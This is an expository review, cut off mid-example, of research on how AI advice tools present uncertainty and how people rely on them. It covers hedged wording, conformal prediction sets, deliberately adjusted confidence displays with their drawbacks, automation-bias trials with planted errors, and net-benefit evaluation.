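In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All four groups could search the web, and three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For two of those three groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

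| Group | Questions right | Agreement with the AI | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points but made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. A company that chose the wording by user ratings would have rejected the one that improved accuracy most. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, presumably because 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

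Surprisingly, the hedges helped even though they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have made people more careful in general. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). Both figures were well above the 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models.

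Hedging every answer would not suit a more accurate tool. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised users' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. By these figures, and ignoring any general effect on caution, hedging every answer helps only if the tool is right less than about 74% of the time. If the tool is right 90% of the time, it would lower users' accuracy by about two points. Hedging only weaker answers, as in the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated, should avoid most of that loss.

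Small differences in wording also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the rates are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of "pretty" and "fairly" may be due to chance. But a designer who treated "fairly sure" and "quite sure" as synonyms could change users' behavior considerably. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people also attach quite different numbers to the same word, such as "likely". In its tests of language models, interpretations of "possible" varied most.

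### Probabilities and intervals

A probability is less ambiguous, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people do not rate advisors lower for giving one. But users can still misread numbers. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had nurses and shift planners try a tool that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences. Each forecast came with a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The professionals often misinterpreted the intervals, and the intervals also made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when it comes from misreading the interval.

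Showing uncertainty in more detail is not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that compared displays marking a language model's uncertainty for each word, for relations within an answer, or for the answer as a whole. Marking each word made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, possibly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

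### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list whose length depends on how uncertain the model is. The usual way to produce one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It lets the designer choose how often the set should contain the true answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure. Suppose a hospital wants its sets to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time:

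1. The hospital collects past cases with known diagnoses that it did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. It gives each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases. Here that is the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 0.85.
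4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The pneumonia patient's set contains viral and bacterial pneumonia. A patient with a 90% chance of viral pneumonia gets a set containing only that diagnosis, while a patient whose three possible diagnoses have chances of 40%, 35% and 25% gets a set containing all three.

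The method works if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past cases. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. The model's probabilities do not have to be calibrated. A poor model still reaches 90%, but with larger sets.

The guarantee holds only on average. Because clots are rare, sets that always included the right form of pneumonia and never included a clot could still reach 90%. The pneumonia patient's set leaves out the clot, which may be the most urgent possibility. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) shows the tradeoff between giving a single label and giving a set. Its model sorted people into those with Parkinson's disease, those with atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls. When it gave one label, it was right 89% of the time overall but identified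 only 10% of the atypical cases. Conformal sets included the right label for 98% of those cases, but the average set contained 1.85 of the three possible labels, so doctors would often still have to tell two conditions apart.

Prediction sets also discard information that a decision may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the link between a coverage guarantee and a decision maker's goals is unclear. For example, if the cut-off for giving antibiotics is a 20% chance of bacterial pneumonia, a patient with a 35% chance should get them and a patient with a 16% chance should not. The prediction set could be "viral or bacterial" for both patients, whereas calibrated probabilities would distinguish them.

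Experiments moderately support showing people sets of possible answers. Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks (identifying objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences) and to receive either no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set. The top-three lists and conformal sets included the correct answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average. People were more accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% when they always saw three answers. The advantage was largest when the set contained a single answer.

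That comparison supports sets only over fixed lists. Participants saw neither the probabilities nor the order of the options, so it didn't test sets against a single answer with a probability. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people were with any kind of help. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared sets with a single answer. Sets were no better, and sometimes worse, on easy images. They helped somewhat on images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

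A designer must also decide whether users may choose an answer outside the set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reviews researchers' warnings that forbidding this can make people's decisions worse. For example, if the set leaves out a clot, a doctor who correctly suspects one would have to give a wrong diagnosis.

### Displaying more confidence than the model has

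There is evidence that people can make better decisions when an AI displays miscalibrated confidence than when it displays calibrated confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and a person's income level from census data. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale between two options, with the middle meaning "unsure". They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

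The researchers first collected several thousand responses and used them to build a two-stage model of how people take advice. In the first stage, called activation, a person either changes their answer or ignores the advice. People changed their answers only about half the time. In the second stage, called integration, the size of the change depends on the person's own confidence and the confidence of the advice.

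The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would give the best final answers according to this model. The display replaces the log-odds of the recommended answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with *α* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*, where *p* is the probability the advice assigns to that answer. The recommended answer stays the same, but a positive *β* makes it look more certain. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, 50% appears as 73%, 70% as 86% and 90% as 96%. The fitted *β* was large, so even low-confidence advice was displayed with fairly high confidence.

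Overstating a tool's confidence can help users make better decisions. Suppose a calibrated tool is 70% confident in its answers to 100 questions and 90% confident in its answers to another 100. Users follow its advice only if the displayed confidence is at least 80%, and otherwise give their own answer, which is right 60% of the time. If the tool displays its true confidence, they get 60 + 90 = 150 right. If it displays 86% and 96% instead, they follow all the advice and get 70 + 90 = 160 right. The inflated figures help because users demand 80% confidence even though their own answers are right only 60% of the time.

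In the experiments with American participants, the adjusted advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. New participants in the United Kingdom did only the painting and city tasks. The adjusted advice raised their accuracy by 8.5 points on the painting task and 1.7 points on the city task, or 5.2 points overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the results from the two countries. They still describe the work as an initial exploration and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

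### Evidence that miscalibration does harm

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average displayed confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
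| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence made people follow the AI's advice more often here too, but much of the increase was over-reliance. The rate at which people adopted wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%. Only about a quarter of people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and they trusted it as much as people with the calibrated AI trusted theirs.

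The two studies are compatible. Vodrahalli and colleagues used advice that was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so most people gained by following the advice more often. They also fitted their confidence adjustment to how people responded, whereas Li and colleagues set average confidence ten points too high or too low. Overstating confidence seems to help when people underuse advice that is clearly better than their own judgment, and to do harm when it mainly leads them to accept errors.

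### Taking the user's own confidence into account

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) give another reason why calibrated confidence can help users less than expected. A tool may be calibrated on average but not among the cases where the user is confident, or among those where the user is doubtful. They prove that in some such cases, no sensible way of combining the tool's confidence with the user's gives the best decisions, where "sensible" means that users never become less willing to act when either confidence rises.

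As an extreme example, suppose a treatment is worthwhile if the patient has more than a 50% chance of benefiting. Each cell in the table represents 100 patients and shows the share who would benefit.

| | Tool displays 40% | Tool displays 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor leans against treatment | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor leans towards treatment | 70% | 40% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the number displayed. The doctor's opinion is also informative, because 55% of patients benefit when the doctor leans towards treatment and 45% when the doctor leans against it. But the best policy is to treat only when the doctor and the tool disagree, which gives the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients. No sensible doctor would withhold treatment because both favored it. The best sensible policy is to treat unless neither favors it, which gives the right decision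 for 280.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a tool aligned with its user if the true chance of benefit never falls when the tool's or the user's confidence rises. They prove that with perfect alignment, some sensible policy is the best possible. If alignment fails by at most *α*, the best sensible policy is at most 2.5*α* worse than the best possible policy, where a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

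One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the tool separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the tool would first ask for the doctor's opinion and then display 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%. A doctor who treated whenever the number was above 50% would be right for all 300 patients. Unlike the adjustment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, this method makes the number more informative and keeps it true.

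Adjusting an AI's probabilities to match users' confidence may have little practical benefit. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn at random, and could change their guess after seeing an AI's probability. The probability was calibrated for everyone, but the researchers influenced which cards players saw, so that it was less aligned with players' own confidence in one group. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But recalibrating the AI to the confidence of players in the worst group gained only about two points. The researchers expect a finer adjustment to do better. A hospital would also need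 data on its doctors' initial opinions, and asking for them takes time.

### Objections to adjusted confidence

An adjustment that suits one user can harm another. In the 200-question example, an expert who is right 80% of the time alone gets 80 + 90 = 170 right when shown the true figures. With the adjusted display, the expert follows the weaker advice as well and gets 160. Requiring 80% confidence before following advice was a mistake for the novice but sensible for the expert. Real users do not share one fixed cut-off. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point rise in people's initial confidence reduced the odds that they would adopt conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate model of the user, and they did not test experts.

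Users may also learn to correct for the adjustment. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and got immediate feedback. Over 50 rounds, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 86% with a standard one. People who learn that "86%" means 70% will go back to ignoring that advice, and the benefit will disappear. Most real users get slower feedback or none, so the adjustment may work longest on those least able to detect it.

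People who do detect that an AI's stated confidence is miscalibrated may also lose trust in its predictions. In their second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its right advice, so their accuracy did not improve overall.

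A display can also affect how well calibrated users are after they stop using the tool. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a 94%-accurate AI, then worked without it. Only those who had seen an underconfident version of its probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Calibrated probabilities did not help, apparently because such an accurate AI is nearly always very certain and novices already tend to be too certain. This supports showing underconfident probabilities in training, but overconfident ones helped Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants make decisions with an AI, so a single adjusted number is unlikely to suit both training and decision support.

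An adjusted probability can mislead when someone reuses it for another decision. Suppose a hospital orders a confirmatory test whenever the chance that a diagnosis is wrong exceeds 20%. Advice that is right 70% of the time should trigger the test, but if the display shows an adjusted 86%, the implied chance of error is only 14% and the patient would not be tested. An accurate probability can be used for both decisions, even though they need different cut-offs.

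Finally, an adjusted number misstates the model's estimate. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users, but suggest it could serve as a nudge for people who do not fully understand what 70% means. This defense is reasonable if the only aim is a better answer to the question at hand, but a doctor who has to explain a decision to a patient needs to know the real chance of error.

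A designer could try to get the same benefit honestly by showing users how the tool's accuracy compares with that of people working alone: "On cases like this, the tool is right 70% of the time and people working alone are right 60% of the time." Novices would have a reason to follow the advice, and experts who know their own record could still overrule it. None of these studies tested such a display against adjusted confidence.

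## What happens when the advice is wrong

Even a tool that reports its confidence accurately will sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence, and then the user is the last person who can catch the error. In ordinary use, it is hard to tell how well users catch these errors, because the errors are scattered and people may not discover them for weeks. Researchers therefore plant errors in the advice, or pick questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, and observe what people do with the answers.

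### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received marked the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

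| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came from the other three cases, and physicians would have been right on them only about 62% of the time. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on people who read the bad advice was probably larger.

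The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have been better off without advice that was wrong half the time. Errors were also far more common than they should be in any tool a hospital would buy. If each error did the same damage but only one recommendation in ten was wrong, first-choice accuracy would fall by about 3 points instead of 14. Rarer errors might each do more damage, though, because a physician who has seen 50 good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully. The trial does show that bad advice lowered physicians' accuracy even though they had taken a course in evaluating AI output.

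### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients have less knowledge to check advice against, and they have to describe the problem themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

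The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
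| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right action about as often and was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. Participants with and without a chatbot tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

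Much of the loss came before anyone had to judge the advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

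The rest of the loss came from participants' choices among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. When asked to justify a decision, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few handled errors well. One seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

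This failure differs from the one in the Pakistani trial because nobody planted errors and the right answer usually appeared in the conversation. However, participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than people with real symptoms.

The data are from August to October 2024, and today's models are much better. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit. Their results give some reason for doubt. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, but fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When another language model simulated the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

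### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer and has no better one can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could leave a question blank or write that they did not know. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

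In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for answering "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Without AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: live model | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
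| 1b: recorded wrong answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence also rated | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment rule repeated at every question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears without a request | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the unpaid conditions, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced some answers people would otherwise have got right. Average confidence on a 0–100 scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

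Payment helped somewhat. In Study 3, it reduced the number of questions on which participants asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised the share of right answers with AI from 11% to 16%. Participants with AI still did much worse than those without it. Based on the Study 3 figures, a paid participant lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

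The payment rule is the same as the AA-Omniscience net score's, which rewards answering on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 gave an average confidence of 73.5. Someone who is 73.5% sure should answer, so most of these people were probably responding correctly to the incentive but badly overestimating their chance of being right. That would explain why paying for accuracy did so little to bring back "I don't know" answers.

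Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that. Nothing warned them about the model's accuracy, and most people's experience is that chatbots are good at answering questions about films. Trusting the advice may therefore have been reasonable, even though the researchers had arranged for it to be usually wrong. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, they would often be replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer, which would be an improvement.

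Some of the effect may also come from inattentive participants. The base payment was £0.30, and the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer. A participant rushing to finish would leave the answer blank without AI but could copy the model's answer when it was available.

The choice of model matters less than it might seem. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of these questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A better model would therefore mislead people on fewer questions, but they would have no obvious reason to be more doubtful of its remaining wrong answers, and its good record on other questions might make them less doubtful.

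### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation might help a reader spot where the AI's reasoning fails, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that whether it helps depends heavily on the task. In its first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected another model's answer. They could change their answer each time.

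| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer and was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. With 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

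The result was quite different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Eighty students each answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. "Wrong advice corrected" means the student chose the right answer when the AI's answer was wrong.

| What students saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
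| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students accept right answers and catch wrong ones, and the students who saw them were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. A separate experiment with 100 students and visual puzzles found no such benefit. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, although the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

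The most likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a passage against the passage, but can't easily compare a description of shapes with the shapes. This could also explain why the radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning that they could compare with a scan. But the two tasks also used different models, and ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers, which made the probability display less useful. Each group had only 20 students. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

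### Making people stop and think

Designers can also slow users down before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 participants. Depending on the version, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary displays that gave the answer and an explanation at once. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more.

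Kim and colleagues found the same conflict with first-person hedges, but it does not always occur. In the experiments with visual puzzles and LSAT questions, the format with the highest average ratings for clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy. That format was the probability display for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5's explanation for the LSAT questions. People seem to dislike extra steps more than extra information.

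In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial with planted errors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make physicians more careful without slowing them down. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI each evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, which showed the average rating from three language models of different families.

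The physicians with the extra display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is roughly half the size of the loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the model and participants were different. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so some of the gain could have come from physicians trusting good recommendations more.

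The researchers call this display a nudge, but it in effect gave physicians a second opinion, because the lights showed which recommendations three other models had rated as doubtful. Planted errors also favor such a system, because ChatGPT had not made these mistakes. When a model makes its own mistake on a hard case, models trained on similar data may well make it too, and the light would then be green. A trial that used the model's own errors would better show how the lights would work in a hospital.

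Warnings that appear only where they are needed still look more promising than slowing people down every time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit, based on answers from students who had seen probabilities with the visual puzzles. Their accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had automatically replaced the student's whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart. This estimate comes from existing answers, so the approach still needs a test with new participants.

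### When doubt costs more than trust

Most of these experiments used advice that was wrong about half the time or nearly always, so almost anything that made people more skeptical looked helpful. Good tools are now wrong much less often. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Most medical AI instead takes in all the information at once.

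EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These were simulations, and the physicians worked alone instead of in specialist teams. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), another study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 also outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases.

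Rejecting advice from a tool this accurate can lose more correct diagnoses than it gains. Suppose physicians follow the system's diagnosis on 100 of the hard cases and get 83 right. A warning screen then makes them reject all 17 wrong diagnoses, which no group in these experiments managed, but also one in five of the right ones. They fall back on their own judgment in those 33.6 cases and get 36% of them right. Their total is 66.4 + 12.1 = 78.5, slightly below the 83 they got without the warning.

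More generally, let *a* be the tool's accuracy and *h* the user's accuracy alone, and assume for simplicity that *h* is the same whether the tool is right or wrong. If users reject a share *r* of right advice and *w* of wrong advice, they lose *a* × *r* × (1 − *h*) and gain (1 − *a*) × *w* × *h* compared with always following the tool. Rejecting advice therefore helps only when *w*/*r* is greater than *a*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *a*)*h*). This is how many times likelier users must be to reject wrong advice than right advice:

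| Situation | Tool's accuracy | User's accuracy alone | How much likelier users must be to reject wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors planted in half the cases | 50% | 60% (assumed) | 0.7 times |
| Microsoft's emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 4.5 times |
| Microsoft's hard cases | 83% | 36% | 8.7 times |

In the first row, users would gain even by rejecting advice at random, which is why a trial with many planted errors can make a crude warning look useful. With Microsoft's system, they would need to reject a much larger share of wrong answers than right ones. The students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions rejected at least 47.5% of wrong answers and 10.8% of right ones, a ratio of at least 4.4. That would be about enough for the emergency cases but probably not for the hard ones. Cases the system gets wrong are also likely to be difficult for physicians, which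 would raise the required ratio further.

Physicians may already reject too much good advice, and extra warnings would hardly solve that problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own.

The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, although some are more dangerous than others. A hospital could reasonably accept a few more wrong diagnoses overall if a warning prevented the most dangerous ones, such as one that sends home a patient with a bleed around the brain. The calculation also relies on the system's 83%, which comes from cases in which nobody had to get the facts from a frightened or forgetful patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will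 talk to MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Because MAI-DxO chooses what to ask, the study could show whether better questions recover some of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out.

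## Scoring a tool by the decisions it produces

To decide whether a tool, or a warning added to it, is worth having, an evaluator has to assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake, then compare the total harm from the mistakes people make without the tool or warning and with it. The difference is its decision value.

Decision value depends on how people use a tool. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a related quantity, the value of information, as how much a signal such as an AI's advice could reduce a person's expected loss if that person used it optimally. The value of information is never negative, because a perfect user would ignore useless advice, but decision value can be, because real users sometimes give up a good judgment of their own for bad advice.

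### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use decision curve analysis to put different mistakes on one scale. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with the example of prostate biopsies. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of dangerous cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each dangerous cancer found, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, someone with a cut-off of *p* considers a miss (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm.

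The formula for net benefit uses the same ratio:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, a true positive is an ill patient whom the tool flags, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it flags. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a trader who earns in one currency and spends in another, with *p*/(1 − *p*) as the exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 ill patients in every 100 with no false positives. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one, and a tool is worth using only if it does better than both.

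Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit is a rescaled version of expected loss. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is also a rescaled version of expected loss, but only for someone who considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. They used an AI model to identify the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions, used in more than half the papers.

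### Two tools compared

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two tools for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. If a miss counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the hospital should flag a patient when the probability of illness is above 1/11, or about 9%.

| | Ill patients caught | Healthy patients cleared | Misses | False alarms | Loss | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
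| Clinicians alone | 80% | 75% | 20 | 225 | 425 | 0.0575 |
| Tool A, always followed | 95% | 70% | 5 | 270 | 320 | 0.0680 |
| Tool B, always followed | 85% | 80% | 15 | 180 | 330 | 0.0670 |

Each miss adds 10 to the loss, and each false alarm adds 1. Tool A has the lowest loss and the highest net benefit. It would fail an accuracy test, because it is right for 72.5% of patients, while clinicians alone are right for 75.5%.

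But clinicians do not always follow the tools. Say they follow Tool A for 70% of patients, perhaps because they tire of its false alarms, and Tool B for 95%. For the other patients they use their own judgment, with the same average results as clinicians alone. The expected losses are:

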